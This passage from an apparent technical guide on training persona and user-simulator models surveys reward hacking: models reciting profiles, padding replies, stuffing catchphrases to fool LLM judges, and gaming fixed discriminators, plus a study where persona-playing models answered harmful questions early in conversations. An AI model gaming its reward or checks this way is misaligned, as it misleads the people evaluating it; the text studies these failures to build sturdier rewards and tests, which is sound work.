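| Reciting the persona | "I am a night-shift nurse and I have been depressed since my divorce." | It repeats the profile |
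| Piling on character markers | "Night shift. So tired. Nurse life, you know." | It sounds like her |
| Saying very little | "I suppose." | It contradicts nothing |
| Telling everything at once | "No, and I can't sleep, and it's all been worse since the divorce." | Every detail fits |

The last answer is a fault only because it comes too soon. A trainee therapist should have to draw these facts out, but a score that counts how much of the profile appears in the whole conversation would be the same if it all came in the first message. Language models tend to reveal too much early on when they play people. *Towards User Simulators That Stay on Task and Still Sound Natural* (Gul, Laban and colleagues, 2026) reports that in their first message to a chat assistant, real users revealed 56% of what they wanted, while two commercial models playing those users revealed 70% to 77%.

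A fix for one fault can encourage another. For example, rewarding replies that show more of the persona discourages noncommittal ones such as "I suppose", but it also encourages the model to recite its persona description.

### When character markers fool the judge

Zhu (2026), in *Structured Style-Rewrite with Chain-of-Thought Planning for Low-Resource Character Dialogue*, had models rewrite plain Chinese sentences in the style of fictional characters. The models included GLM-4.7, a large model that Zhu prompted, and Qwen3-1.7B, a much smaller one that Zhu trained for the task.

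GLM-4.7 filled its rewrites with words typical of each character, whether or not they fitted. In one example, the models had to rewrite a line in which Zhongli, a dignified character from a fantasy game, says he has no special plans for the weekend and will keep training. GLM-4.7 left out the weekend and had him study alchemy to strengthen his contract with the land of Liyue. The trained model kept the meaning and changed a few small words to make the sentence more formal.

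| Measure | GLM-4.7 | Trained Qwen3-1.7B |
|---|---|---|
| Persona, LLM judge (1–5) | 4.92 | 3.14 |
| Relevance, LLM judge (1–5) | 3.93 | 4.77 |
| Style, automatic score (0–1) | 0.958 | 0.730 |
| Similarity of meaning, automatic score | 0.614 | 0.878 |
| Valid Style Score | 0.194 | 0.632 |
| Naturalness, human raters (1–5) | 3.02 | 2.83 |
| Faithful meaning, human raters (1–5) | 3.24 | 4.41 |

The judge gave GLM-4.7 an almost perfect persona score of 0.958. The Valid Style Score corrects for lost meaning by counting a rewrite's style only if its similarity to the original meaning is above 0.75, and giving it 0 otherwise. GLM-4.7 scored 0.194 on this measure, which suggests that only about a fifth of its rewrites met the similarity threshold.

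Asking the judge separate questions helps in some cases. It detected some of the damage when asked about relevance, but it gave full marks on every question to a rewrite that added content when the model was only supposed to change the style. The original sentence expressed the hope that an earthquake had not frightened anyone, and GLM-4.7 added a cat noise, a star emoticon and an invitation to come and chat with the character. Zhu calls the invitation unrelated to the earthquake, which seems harsh, since offering company to frightened people is reasonable.

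Even the five human raters, who were told to mark down forced catchphrases, found GLM-4.7 the most natural. Familiar vocabulary may have swayed them, as Zhu suggests, or GLM-4.7 may simply write better because it is a much larger model.

The study did not train GLM-4.7, so the model wasn't exploiting a reward, but the results show what a reward from such a judge would reinforce. The study covers only single sentences, and a character's catchphrases would probably become more tiresome over sixty turns.

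Models can also exploit flaws in preference pairs. Zhu's model wrote out its reasoning before each rewrite, and with ordinary DPO it learned to tell good examples from bad ones by differences in the reasoning. By step 60 it ranked every pair correctly, yet its Valid Style Score ended at 0.610, the same as before DPO. Giving both examples in a pair the same reasoning text raised the score to 0.632. Zhu also removed pairs whose lengths differed too much, so that the model couldn't learn to prefer longer or shorter examples.

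### When the judge has the right answer

A model can fool a judge even when the judge sees what a real person said. *Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue* (Gandhi, Bhatia and Goodman, 2026) trained Qwen2.5-3B to predict the next line of everyday conversations written by people. A judge compared each prediction with the real line and awarded up to one point each for similar meaning and for including all the same information.

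During training, the judge's reward rose to about 1.4 out of 2, or about 1.8 if the model reasoned before replying. Two annotators then compared the models' lines with the real ones, without knowing which was which. The untrained model won 36.5% of these comparisons and a model with ordinary supervised training won 47.25%, but the two models trained with the judge won none.

The judge-trained models wrote long, over-polite replies, reaffirmed what the other speaker had said and asked needless questions. Some put several alternative replies in brackets. This makes sense because a reply that covers more possibilities is more likely to include the information in the real line, and the completeness score doesn't penalize the extra material. Gandhi and colleagues filtered out the simpler tricks and added a reward based on length, but other tricks appeared.

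One paper's best model was trained without a judge. It reasoned before replying, and training rewarded reasoning that made the actual reply from a real conversation more probable. The model won 49.75% of its comparisons, about the same share as the real replies. This method requires real conversations to imitate, which most persona projects don't have.

#### Length

The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) calls exploiting writing style, especially length, the most common form of reward hacking. In *CPO* (2025), a study of role-play training with a judge, the average reply reached the maximum length within a few steps unless the reward penalized long replies. *Writing-Zero* (2025) found that a creative-writing model learned to append explanations and praise of its own work. These additions averaged 417 of the response's 1,872 units, compared with 58 of 1,292 under the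 paper's own training method.

A stronger judge doesn't remove the problem. *RLAR* (2026) reports that models trained with GPT-5 as the judge wrote outputs 30% longer than models whose rewards came partly from fixed rules. For a persona such as Marek, the bus driver who answers questions with short complaints, longer replies are themselves out of character.

### Combining several rewards

Rewarding several qualities at once can make the reward harder to exploit, but the result depends on how the trainer combines the scores. Suppose one judge scores persona and another scores responsiveness. A response that recites the persona's profile gets 1.0 for persona and 0.1 for responsiveness, while a decent but imperfect answer gets 0.5 for both. The recitation ranks higher if the trainer averages the two scores (0.55 to 0.5), but the answer ranks higher if the trainer multiplies them (0.25 to 0.1)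 or takes the lower one (0.5 to 0.1).

Kuaishou's GameMind Lab took the minimum in its *KuaiRP Series Role-playing Models Technical Report* (2026). After supervised training, its game characters had three recurring faults: replies grew longer as conversations went on, broke the formatting rules, or copied earlier lines. The reward was

R = min(R_format, R_length, R_diversity)

with each part either 0 or 1. The character's speech had to be 1 to 100 characters long, not counting descriptions of actions. For diversity, a program compared each new sentence a with each earlier sentence b by the pairs of neighbouring characters they contain:

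J(a, b) = |G(a) ∩ G(b)| / |G(a) ∪ G(b)|

where G is the set of pairs. If J exceeded 0.4 for any two sentences, the reply scored 0.

These rules need no judge, so a model can't earn reward by flattering one, but it can still exploit the rules. A model that only said "Mm" would get full marks, because the diversity check ignores sentences shorter than five characters. A model could also become wordier by describing its character's actions at length.

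The diversity rule can penalize consistency. Suppose Nora has said "I work nights." If she later says "I work nights now," the two sentences share 10 of 13 character pairs, so J is 0.77 and she scores 0. If she contradicts herself by saying "I work days," they share 4 of 14, so J is 0.29 and she scores 1. Depressed patients often return to the same complaint, so this rule would suit them badly. Applying it only to long passages copied word for word would be safer.

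A gate is another way to stop a model from trading one quality for another. *Evaluating and Rewarding LALMs for Expressive Role-Play TTS via Mean Continuation Log-Probability* (Ren, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes training a model to speak given lines in character. The reward for expressive style falls to zero if a speech recogniser gets too many of the line's text characters wrong. Ren, Li and colleagues warn that without this gate, the model could learn "expressive gibberish".

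The drawback of gates and minimums is that the model learns nothing from a GRPO group in which every conversation fails. The model therefore has to pass the gate some of the time before reinforcement learning begins, which is one reason to start with supervised training.

#### Describing a trait instead of showing it

Phan, Huynh and colleagues (2026), in *MIMESIS*, used a softer penalty. They trained simulated customers to show one of 13 kinds of realistic behaviour, such as judging an answer by a standard they had never mentioned. The reward was

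R = (2.0e + 1.5p + 1.0n + 0.5c) / 5

where e scores whether the behaviour appeared, p its timing, n how natural the customer sounded and c consistency with the facts of the case. If the customer described the behaviour instead of showing it, for example by announcing that he had a secret standard, the reward was halved.

If each score runs from 0 to 1, a customer who gets everything right earns 1.0. An announcement that the judge gives full marks earns 0.5 after halving. A customer who talks naturally and gets the facts right but never shows the behaviour earns only 0.3, so training could still favour the announcement. A customer who shows the behaviour perfectly but contradicts the facts of the case earns 0.9. Phan and colleagues acknowledge that a high reward doesn't guarantee consistency. For a persona with a fixed biography, consistency would need a much larger weight or would have to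 be a condition for earning any reward.

### UserLM-2.0

Gul and colleagues trained UserLM-2.0 to play the human user of a chat assistant. They rewarded it for adhering to a task, such as getting help with a letter, rather than to a personality, but their study is still the most thorough public test of how to keep a simulated person from exploiting its reward.

The team started with 199,249 conversations from WildChat, a collection of people's chats with ChatGPT. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on the users' messages, then trained it with GRPO on 10,000 tasks. For each task, the model played the user in eight conversations of up to six user messages, with Qwen3.5-9B playing the assistant.

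#### The reward

The reward for a conversation is

R = quality × (coverage + naturalness + termination)

Quality is 0 if the simulated user copies its instructions, repeats an earlier message word for word or starts writing the assistant's part, and 1 otherwise. Coverage is the share of the task's sub-goals that the user raises, according to a judge. Naturalness depends on a discriminator, a small model trained to tell real users from simulated ones. It is 1 if the discriminator gives the conversation more than a 50% chance of being real, and 0 otherwise. Termination is 0.2 if the user ends the conversation after raising every sub-goal, −0.2 if the user ends it too soon, and 0 if the user never ends it.

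An invented task might have four sub-goals: get a draft of a cover letter, explain a career gap, make the tone warmer and shorten the result.

| Conversation | Quality | Coverage | Naturalness | Termination | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good: raises the four points over several messages, then ends | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.2 | 2.2 |
| Front-loaded: puts all four in one polished message, then ends | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.2 | 1.2 |
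| Ended too soon: raises two points, then ends | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | −0.2 | 1.3 |
| Copied: repeats its instructions word for word | 0 | – | – | – | 0 |

Only the discriminator stands in the way of front-loading. If the front-loaded message fooled it, that conversation would earn 2.2 as well.

Because the terms inside the brackets are added, a high score on one can also make up for a low score on another. The conversation that ended too soon gets a slightly higher reward than the front-loaded one, although the user gave up halfway. The discriminator partly guards against this because its input includes the task as well as the messages, and the users in its real examples carried out the whole task. If it marked the short conversation as unnatural, that conversation's reward would fall to 0.3.

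If these four conversations formed one GRPO group, their advantages would be 1.31, 0.03, 0.16 and −1.50. The copied conversation lowers the average reward so much that training would slightly reinforce the two mediocre ones. Once the model stops copying, the average rises and those two fall below it.

#### A fuller specification for the judge

If the simulated user and the judge had the same list of sub-goals, the user could get full coverage by paraphrasing the list. Gul and colleagues therefore give the user only a general description, such as "get help with a cover letter", while the judge has the detailed list. The user has to work out what someone with that aim would ask for.

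If the list were too detailed, the user could cover its sub-goals only by luck. GPT-5.3 first extracted specific sub-goals from each real conversation, then rewrote them so that someone could infer them from the general description.

A persona trainer could likewise give the judge details of manner and traits that the model doesn't see. The model might receive "a depressed nurse who avoids talking about herself", while the judge checks for short answers, changes of subject and reluctance to accept help. This wouldn't work for biographical facts. If only the judge is given the fact that the nurse divorced two years ago, the model will invent a date and the judge will mark it wrong.

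#### A discriminator that keeps learning

In early experiments, Gul and colleagues trained the discriminator once and left it fixed. Within 75 steps, the simulated user had maximised the naturalness reward by writing much longer messages and taking fewer turns.

The reason is easiest to see with an ideal discriminator, trained on equal numbers of real and simulated conversations. For a conversation x, its estimate of the chance that x is real would be

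D(x) = p_real(x) / (p_real(x) + p_model(x))

where p_real and p_model are the probabilities of x among real and simulated conversations. Suppose 5% of real users open with a very long message, but only 1% of the simulated ones do. A long opening then looks real, with D = 0.05/0.06 = 0.83, and earns the reward. Training makes it more common until, say, 60% of the simulated users do it. The fixed discriminator still gives 0.83. One retrained on the new conversations would give 0.05/0.65 = 0.08, and the reward would disappear.

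The team retrained the discriminator every 25 steps. Half of its simulated examples came from the latest 25 steps and half from earlier in training. The team gave it only the user's messages, because the assistant's style would have revealed which conversations were simulated.

Including older examples in the discriminator's training batches stops the model from returning to an abandoned trick. Ma, Lahrichi and colleagues (2026), in *Persistent Negatives for Adversarial Black-Box On-Policy Distillation*, studied this in models learning to imitate GPT-5's answers. They point out that if a model moves from invented answers to unhelpful refusals, a discriminator trained only on fresh examples gets few invented answers and may stop penalising them. Replacing half of each batch with older examples improved the final models by 1.0 to 2.0 percentage points compared with using only fresh ones. It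 also cut the number of times the discriminator did worse than chance on fresh replies from six to one. The gain in quality is small, but it required no extra discriminator training.

In *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (2025), the model began exploiting a fixed discriminator after about 300 steps, with replies of up to 1,300 tokens. Training stayed stable for thousands of steps when the discriminator was continually updated.

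#### What the safeguards achieved

The final test used 2,000 tasks, with four conversations for each. Three discriminators rated naturalness, and a conversation passed if at least one of them scored it 0.5 or higher. To be valid, a conversation also had to meet the quality check, cover at least 80% of the sub-goals and end with the user's signal. The table compares ways of rewarding naturalness, with all figures in percent.

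| Naturalness reward | Quality | Coverage | Passed naturalness | Valid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised training only | 75.9 | 76.0 | 68.2 | 27.8 |
| Fixed discriminator | 95.8 | 88.7 | 11.3 | 7.8 |
| Judge rates naturalness from 1 to 5 | 98.0 | 91.6 | 14.0 | 10.5 |
| Judge picks the real conversation from a pair | 96.6 | 92.8 | 24.5 | 7.0 |
| No naturalness reward | 94.0 | 90.4 | 42.0 | 20.7 |
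| Retrained discriminator (UserLM-2.0) | 89.8 | 88.0 | 71.8 | 46.2 |

Using the fixed discriminator or either judge as the naturalness reward left the model less natural than using no naturalness reward. These versions still had excellent scores for quality and coverage, so a team that looked only at those two scores would have picked one of the worst models.

Gul and colleagues conclude that developers should limit the use of LLM judges for naturalness. Their evidence is strong for the one they tested, Qwen3.5-9B without reasoning, but that judge was weak, and a better one might do less harm. With the best of ten prompts, the judge they used could tell a real conversation from a simulated one 71% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

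The termination reward was small, but without it the share of conversations that the user ended fell from 82.8% to 32.6%, and only 18.1% were valid.

The rise in valid conversations from 27.8% to 46.2% is large, but it came mostly from better adherence to the task. The three discriminators disagreed about naturalness:

| Discriminator | Supervised training only | UserLM-2.0 | Real users |
|---|---|---|---|
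| Trained to detect this particular simulator | 25.3 | 9.4 | 96.4 |
| Trained on all the simulators in the study | 50.7 | 36.1 | 84.3 |
| Pangram, a commercial AI-text detector | 50.7 | 59.2 | 85.1 |

Two of the three discriminators scored the model as less natural after reinforcement learning than before. The pass rate still rose slightly, from 68.2% to 71.8%, because a conversation passes if it fools at least one discriminator. The paper's claim that training didn't sacrifice naturalness therefore depends on this lenient rule. The low score from the specialised discriminator suggests that the model picked up new habits, even though retraining prevented the crude ones.

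After reinforcement learning, some of the model's behaviour became more human. Only 4.3% of its messages raised none of the sub-goals, compared with 18.6% before and 6.9% for real users. It returned to earlier points about as often as people do. But it used a median of 59 words for each sub-goal, up from 54, compared with 34 for real users. Complex tasks remained hard, and the share of valid conversations fell from 91% for tasks with one sub-goal to 13% for tasks with seven.

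This method is hard to copy for persona training, mainly because there are too few real conversations to learn from. A discriminator can learn what real chat users sound like from WildChat, but no similar dataset exists for a single persona such as Marek. A team could train the discriminator on real therapy clients in general, which would discourage tidy, over-helpful patients. It would also discourage unusual ones, because the discriminator would classify a persona who talks like few real clients as simulated. The reward would have to give the persona judge's score enough weight to offset that.

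### Checking your own reward

The check that takes the least work comes before training. The team writes a few cheating replies by hand, like Nora's answers at the start of this section, and some good ones, then scores them all with the planned reward. If a recited profile scores higher than a good answer, the model will probably learn to recite its profile during reinforcement learning.

During training, a second judge from a different model family should score samples without contributing to the reward. The tricks that worked on the training judge of Gandhi and colleagues were less effective against Claude Opus 4.5, a much stronger model that was too expensive to use for every reward. The two judges had agreed reasonably well before training, with correlations above 0.5 on both qualities the reward measured. But training produced replies unlike those the team had used to compare the judges,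 so the comparison has to continue throughout training. A second judge may also share the first one's biases, such as favoring long replies or catchphrases, so it can't be the only check.

Someone also has to read the conversations, both a random sample and those with the highest rewards. Gul and colleagues discovered by reading that the model trained against a fixed discriminator had settled on a narrow range of message lengths and turn counts. Reading can also explain a bad score. In *RLAR*, three models scored exactly 0 on a school mathematics test, and inspection showed that they were writing their answers in the format of a different test.

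Length and repetition are easy to track automatically. People repeat themselves too. When users raised a sub-goal in real conversations with chat assistants, they had raised it before 39% of the time. The useful target is therefore the human range, or the supervised model's range if there are no human data. For a persona, the team can also track how many words each reply shares with the profile and how many of the profile's facts appear in the first reply.

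Gul and colleagues used such statistics to choose which version of the model to keep, selecting from those with at least 85% coverage the one whose message lengths and numbers of turns were closest to those of real users. Checking the same figures during training would have revealed their failed rewards early, since the models trained with judges ended up averaging as many as 400 words per message. If the reward keeps rising while the second judge's score falls or the replies move away from the human range, the team should go back to the last version before this began and change the reward before training further.

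## Testing on conversations longer than those in training

Researchers usually test on conversations no longer than those they trained on, so a persona that stays consistent in every test may still fade a few dozen turns later. Length generalisation means that the model stays consistent in conversations longer than the training ones. Two other findings are easy to mistake for it. In the table, L is the number of turns in the longest training conversation.

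| Claim | Training examples | Test conversations |
|---|---|---|
| The persona is stable within the trained range | Up to L turns | Up to L turns |
| The persona is stable beyond the trained range (length generalisation) | Up to L turns | Several times L turns |
| Training on single replies carries over to conversations | One message and one reply | Several rounds |

Evidence for one claim gives little support to the others. For example, a model trained on 60-turn conversations may fail at turn 80, and a model that learned a skill from single replies and still shows it after ten rounds may lose it by the fiftieth.

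### Scores by length after reinforcement learning

People often cite Abdulhai and colleagues for the claim that reinforcement learning keeps personas stable in long conversations. The table shows average prompt-to-line consistency by conversation length.

| Role and training | 10 turns | 20 turns | 40 turns | 60 turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patient, untrained | 0.738 | 0.680 | 0.638 | 0.571 |
| Patient, supervised | 0.673 | 0.573 | 0.473 | 0.523 |
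| Patient, KTO | 0.580 | 0.380 | 0.225 | 0.170 |
| Patient, PPO | 0.953 | 0.900 | 0.884 | 0.877 |
| Student, untrained | 0.848 | 0.798 | 0.823 | 0.829 |
| Student, PPO | 0.990 | 1.000 | 0.997 | 0.990 |
| Open conversation, untrained | 0.488 | 0.609 | 0.665 | 0.714 |
| Open conversation, PPO | 0.980 | 0.980 | 0.970 | 0.993 |

The training dialogues had the same four lengths, so these scores can only show stability within the trained range. The paper variously gives the lengths in "turns", "lines", "utterances" and "rounds". The lengths probably count every message, because 1,200 conversations averaging 32.5 messages make 39,000 lines, the total that Abdulhai and colleagues report. A patient in a 60-turn conversation would therefore speak about thirty times.

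The paper's claim that consistency after PPO "remains stable or improves" as dialogues get longer holds for students and conversation partners, but not for the patient, whose score fell by 0.076 between 10 and 60 turns. The untrained patient's score fell by 0.167. The trained patient's decline could be chance, because its standard error is about 0.06, with 40 test conversations spread over four lengths and only about ten behind each PPO score.

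An average over a whole conversation also hides what happens at the end of it. If the first 40 turns of a long conversation resemble a separate 40-turn conversation, the untrained patient's score for turns 41 to 60 is

(60 × 0.571 − 40 × 0.638) / 20 = 0.44

which is much worse than the 0.571 in the table. The same calculation for the PPO patient gives 0.95 for the first ten turns, 0.85 for the next ten, 0.87 for turns 21 to 40 and 0.86 for turns 41 to 60. On these figures, the trained patient slips a little early on and then holds steady, while the untrained one keeps getting worse. A plateau would be encouraging for longer conversations, but the standard error of the last figure is about 0.17, far too large to establish one.

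A score can rise even if a model hasn't become better at keeping its persona. The untrained conversation partner's score rose from 0.488 to 0.714 as its conversations grew longer, perhaps because its later lines became more general and so contradicted less.

Abdulhai and colleagues ran conversations of 200 and 300 turns only with models they had not yet fine-tuned. They do not report running the PPO models at these lengths, which would have tested length generalisation directly.

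Merrill and Srivastava's simulated public meetings come closer to such a test because they had far more turns than the training examples. In the appeal court hearings, before fine-tuning, a classifier's accuracy at recognising the speakers simulated by Qwen fell from early to late turns by 0.302 and 0.353 in the two versions of the data. After fine-tuning, accuracy rose over the same turns by 0.160 and 0.109. But the history in the model's context stayed as short as in training, so a test of length generalisation should state its length in tokens as well as turns.

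### From single replies to conversations

Much of the public data for post-training consists of single exchanges, so developers rely on skills carrying over to longer conversations. *TurnWise* (Graf, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2026) measured how well general response quality carries over. The researchers placed up to seven related requests and answers before a request, and a judge compared the model's reply with the same model's reply to the request on its own. If the earlier exchanges don't reduce quality, the reply given in conversation should win half of these comparisons.

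Olmo 3 7B had a win rate of 30.1% after supervised training mainly on single exchanges. Adding 10,000 synthetic conversations to that training raised the win rate to 42.9%. In the preference training stage, adding 20,000 conversations raised it from 35.0% to 44.2%. The skills learned from single exchanges therefore carried over only partly to longer conversations, and some training on conversations recovered much of the loss. The extra supervised training also lowered the model's MMLU score from 66.7 to 61.4, while the extra preference data caused no such drop.

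The synthetic conversations were easy to make because they didn't need a user simulator. A model wrote several paraphrases of a request, or related questions, without seeing any answers, and the researchers placed these before the original request as earlier user messages. Both the training and the test conversations had at most eight user messages, so *TurnWise* doesn't test whether the training works in longer conversations. A stronger model wrote the earlier answers in the test conversations, so the test also doesn't measure how Olmo's own mistakes would affect its later answers.

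### DIAL

*DIAL* (2026) describes a method for setting how strongly a model follows an instruction. An appendix tests whether the effect of training on single replies lasts through ten rounds of conversation, and whether a change to the training data helps. The instructions in this test are to include a concept, such as characters from superhero stories, so the results apply to personas only by analogy.

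Training starts with a teacher made from the model itself. The frozen model predicts the next token twice, once without the instruction (π_0) and once with it (π_1). The teacher combines the two predictions:

π_α ∝ π_0^(1−α) × π_1^α

This is classifier-free guidance, one of the methods Li and colleagues tested for strengthening a prompt. With α = 1, the teacher behaves like the prompted model. With α = 2, it exaggerates the instruction's effect. For example, if the instruction doubles a word's probability from 0.1 to 0.2, the word's weight becomes 0.2²/0.1 = 0.4 before rescaling.

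Running two predictions for every token is slow, so *DIAL* trains a small adapter to produce the same effect in one pass. The adapter sits at one layer of the model and changes the activation h at every token:

h′ = h + max(τ − ⟨u, h⟩, 0) × u

It then adjusts the length of the resulting vector. The formula sets the same kind of minimum as activation capping, but capping uses one fixed direction, while this adapter uses the text of the instruction and the 16 activations it edited most recently to calculate a new direction u and a new minimum τ for each token. During training, the steered model writes its own replies, and the adapter learns to make the model's predictions on them match the teacher's. The model's original weights don't change.

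The conversation test used Gemma 2 9B and 100 concepts that were not in the training data. Each conversation had ten requests, and all the replies stayed in the context. Two judge models scored each reply from 0 to 2 on how well it expressed the concept. The overall score combined this with the reply's fluency and how well it answered the request.

The researchers also trained a LoRA version, which learns small additions to the model's weights instead of editing activations. It reads the concept and the strength from a short line at the start of its first reply. The table shows the results when each method received the concept only once. For the adapter, the concept was set at the start and every token of the conversation was steered.

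| Method | Concept, round 1 | Concept, round 2 | Concept, round 10 | Overall, round 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction in the first message | 1.44 | 0.64 | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| LoRA version | 1.62 | 0.46 | 0.14 | 0.16 |
| Adapter | 1.55 | 1.13 | 0.69 | 0.75 |

By round 10, the prompted model and the LoRA version expressed the concept about as much as a model with no instruction, which scored 0.16. The adapter kept expressing the concept for longer, but over rounds 2 to 10 it scored 0.65 points lower than it did on the same requests asked alone. Because the requests were the same, the drop can't be explained by later requests being harder.

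#### Adding unrelated earlier turns

The researchers then put one to four unrelated turns, of 200 to 700 tokens, before half of the training requests and changed nothing else. The adapter's overall score stayed between 1.33 and 1.49 through all ten rounds, compared with 0.75 at round 10 without the extra turns. Training took 12.0 GPU-hours instead of 4.06.

The likely reason is that the original adapter had been trained only at the start of conversations, where activations don't yet reflect a long history. Adding unrelated turns trained it on other histories without requiring a coherent long dialogue. This is worth trying before a persona team generates thousands of sixty-turn conversations, but unrelated text can't teach a model to stay consistent with facts it invented earlier or to recover from a slip.

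The result also goes slightly beyond the trained range in number of turns, since the model trained with at most four earlier turns and the last test request had nine rounds before it. It may not exceed the range in tokens. If the replies kept to the 128-token limit of the paper's other concept tests, nine rounds would total fewer than 1,500 tokens, while four training turns of up to 700 tokens each could total as many as 2,800.

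#### Why the LoRA version failed

The LoRA version scored only 0.12 overall at round 10, even after training with the unrelated turns, and it still lost the concept from the second round. When the researchers repeated its instruction line at the start of every reply, it scored 1.36. This version had apparently learned to use its instruction only when it came just before the reply, so the failure is weak evidence about LoRA in general, which many persona trainers use.

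The adapter uses the instruction at every token, so a prompt that gives the instruction only once is a weak baseline. When every user message included the instruction, plain prompting scored 1.34 overall at round 10, about the same as the adapter with the improved training. Combining the repeated prompt with the original adapter scored 1.47.

### Test questions after a hundred rounds

*Persistent Personas?* reduces the computation needed to test much longer conversations by generating each dialogue once and reusing it as the history for many test questions. Luz de Araujo and colleagues' longest dialogues had 102 rounds. They cut each one at ten evenly spaced points, from 0 rounds to all 102, and placed the resulting history before every question in five test sets. Comparing a model's answers after 0, 11, 22 or more rounds shows how the history affects them.

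Asking one character 450 safety questions at ten points in a shared dialogue requires the model to write 4,500 answers and that one dialogue. If each question had its own 102-round dialogue, the model would have to write 45,900 replies before answering any questions.

For each of the seven models, half of the dialogues were interviews about the character and half were ordinary requests from real users. The researchers repeated every dialogue with the messages in a different order, so a decline couldn't be due to one awkward topic near the end.

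#### Fidelity

Scores for the character's knowledge, style and avoidance of out-of-character remarks fell in both kinds of dialogue. They were significantly lower from round 7 onward in dialogues with ordinary requests, but only in the last rounds of interviews. This difference remained when the researchers compared dialogues with the same number of tokens, so longer answers alone don't explain it.

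Results for interviews were less encouraging on the test questions. Answers about the character's own life and expertise were worse at every later point than with no conversation history, and the decline was not significantly smaller in interviews than in conversations made up of ordinary requests. Larger models lost less fidelity, but even the largest lost a significant amount.

#### Instruction-following

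At the start, models with a persona followed general instructions less well than the same models without one. During interviews, they gradually caught up. With ordinary requests, they improved at first and then declined, as did the models without a persona. A second test uses a program to check constraints such as the number of conjunctions in an answer. It showed few significant changes over time, but models with a persona generally did worse on it too.

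The models caught up as their characters faded and they returned to their default behaviour, so this isn't a success for the persona. The figures for general instructions are also the least reliable. The judge and one author agreed only slightly on which of two answers was better (kappa 0.12), partly because both answers were often acceptable. They agreed almost perfectly on whether a model had refused a question (kappa 0.96).

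#### Safety

At the start of a conversation, models with a persona answered more harmful questions than the same models without one, and also refused more harmless ones. As the conversation went on, their refusals of harmful questions rose, on average, to at least the level of the models without a persona. For example, Gemma 3 27B, playing the vampire Lestat, at first gave advice when asked how to kill someone painfully, but refused after 102 rounds of interview.

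The models refused harmless questions less often as conversations made up of ordinary requests went on, but more often as the interviews did. For example, Gemma, playing the character Mary Sibley, helped a user stage a massacre for a television programme at the start but refused to after 102 rounds.

These safety results matter for persona training because drift partly served as a safety measure. A model trained to remain Lestat for a hundred rounds may also remain willing to answer harmful questions for that long. The study can't show whether this happens, because none of its seven models had special training to keep a persona. A team can find out by asking its trained model the same safety questions at each conversation length.

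### A test of length generalisation

A direct test is to train a model on conversations of up to L turns and score it at L, 2L and 5L turns. If the longest training conversation has 40 turns, the model is scored at 40, 80 and 200. The team should also record the lengths in tokens and check that a 200-turn conversation fits in the model's context window. If it doesn't fit, the software may silently remove the persona description or the early turns.

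Every test conversation should run to 5L. The team can then score the last ten turns before each of the three points, which compares the same conversations at different stages and keeps the early replies out of the averages. Lu and colleagues measured drift over up to 15 turns, averaging each turn over the conversations that had lasted that long. Such averages can change in later turns because certain conversations have ended, even if no model has drifted.

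#### Topics and partners

Topics need to vary because practical requests gradually weaken an assigned character, while emotional and philosophical conversations draw a model away from its default assistant persona. A test could include questions about the character, practical requests, and emotional or personal matters. Each topic should come up early in some conversations and late in others.

Test conversations should pair the trained model with the partner model used in training, a different model, and a fixed list of messages. The fixed messages can't adapt to the persona or drift with it, so they isolate the trained model's own decline. Comparing the results from the two partner models shows whether the trained model has learned to keep its persona in general or only with a familiar partner.

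Three subjects and three partners make nine combinations. The test uses 21 unseen personas in each combination, which gives 189 conversations per model, close to the earlier estimate of about 190.

#### Controls

The test needs at least three versions of the model: the trained model with the persona in its prompt, the untrained model with the same prompt, and the untrained model without a persona. All three get the same subjects and partners, and the judge compares all of their replies with the persona description. The version without a persona shows how much of the score a generic assistant would get anyway. These invented results show how to use it:

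| Version | Last ten turns before 40 | Before 80 | Before 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, no persona | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.56 |
| Untrained, with persona | 0.80 | 0.72 | 0.62 |
| Trained, with persona | 0.93 | 0.91 | 0.78 |

The trained model's lead over the generic assistant is 0.38 at turn 40, 0.36 at turn 80 and 0.22 at turn 200. The persona therefore generalises well to twice the training length, but loses about two-fifths of its effect at five times that length. The loss looks much smaller in the raw score, which is 0.78. Training still helps at turn 200, since the prompted model's lead has almost disappeared by then.

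A further control separates the amount of text from its content. In *ContextEcho*, Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026) studied whether long programming sessions change a model's default assistant manner. At several points in a real session, they asked a question in a separate copy of the context, then asked the same question after meaningless filler text with the same number of characters and pattern of turns. On a scale from 0 to 3, 17 of 23 models scored at least 0.30 lower after the real session than after the filler. One model denied having a favourite programming language after the filler but chose Python after the real session.

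In the main example, a session of 9,643 steps, the gap was present at the first of twelve points and didn't grow steadily. Text from unrelated sessions had a similar effect. This suggests that the kind of text in the context can matter more than how long the session has lasted. But the contexts, as described, held only about 30,000 characters, a small part of such a session, so the later ones may have contained no more text than the earlier ones. The lack of steady growth is therefore weak evidence that length itself is harmless.

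A team training a persona can use the same control by putting filler, or a conversation between other people, before the test messages. If the persona weakens after 200 turns of filler, the model has trouble with long contexts, and training with unrelated earlier turns may be enough. If it weakens only after a conversation the model took part in, the team should look at the model's replies in that conversation. The team can also give the trained model a history written by the untrained one, to test whether it returns to its persona after weaker replies or keeps the persona only when its earlier replies were in character.

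The team can check whether the long training conversations were needed by training a second model on conversations cut to a quarter of L, with the same total number of replies. If both models do equally well at 5L, short conversations are enough for these personas. If the second model falls behind only at 2L and 5L, the long conversations taught the first model something that the short ones didn't.

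## Keeping the model responsive

A model could score high on consistency for 200 turns by repeating its persona whatever the other speaker said, but the conversation would be useless. Responsiveness is how well replies address what the other speaker has just said, asked or shown. Rigidity is sticking to the persona when a reasonable speaker would adapt, answer or change their mind. Rigidity takes four common forms, shown here with invented examples. Three are about Marek, the widowed bus driver who thinks counselling changes nothing.

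| Form of rigidity | Example |
|---|---|
| Ignoring the last message | The counsellor says the fire alarm is ringing and they have to leave. Marek complains about his bus route. |
| Reciting persona facts | The counsellor offers Marek tea. He says he is a 58-year-old bus driver whose wife died in the spring. |
| Refusing a justified change of mind | Marek has slept well for a month since trying the counsellor's advice. He still says that talking changes nothing. |
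| Putting role manners above an explicit request | A student whose exam starts in five minutes asks a Socratic tutor for a formula. The tutor asks what the student thinks it might be. |

A reserved character can still be responsive. When the counsellor asks Marek about his sleep, he says, "I'm up at four anyway," which reveals little but answers the question.

### An early experiment with ninety users

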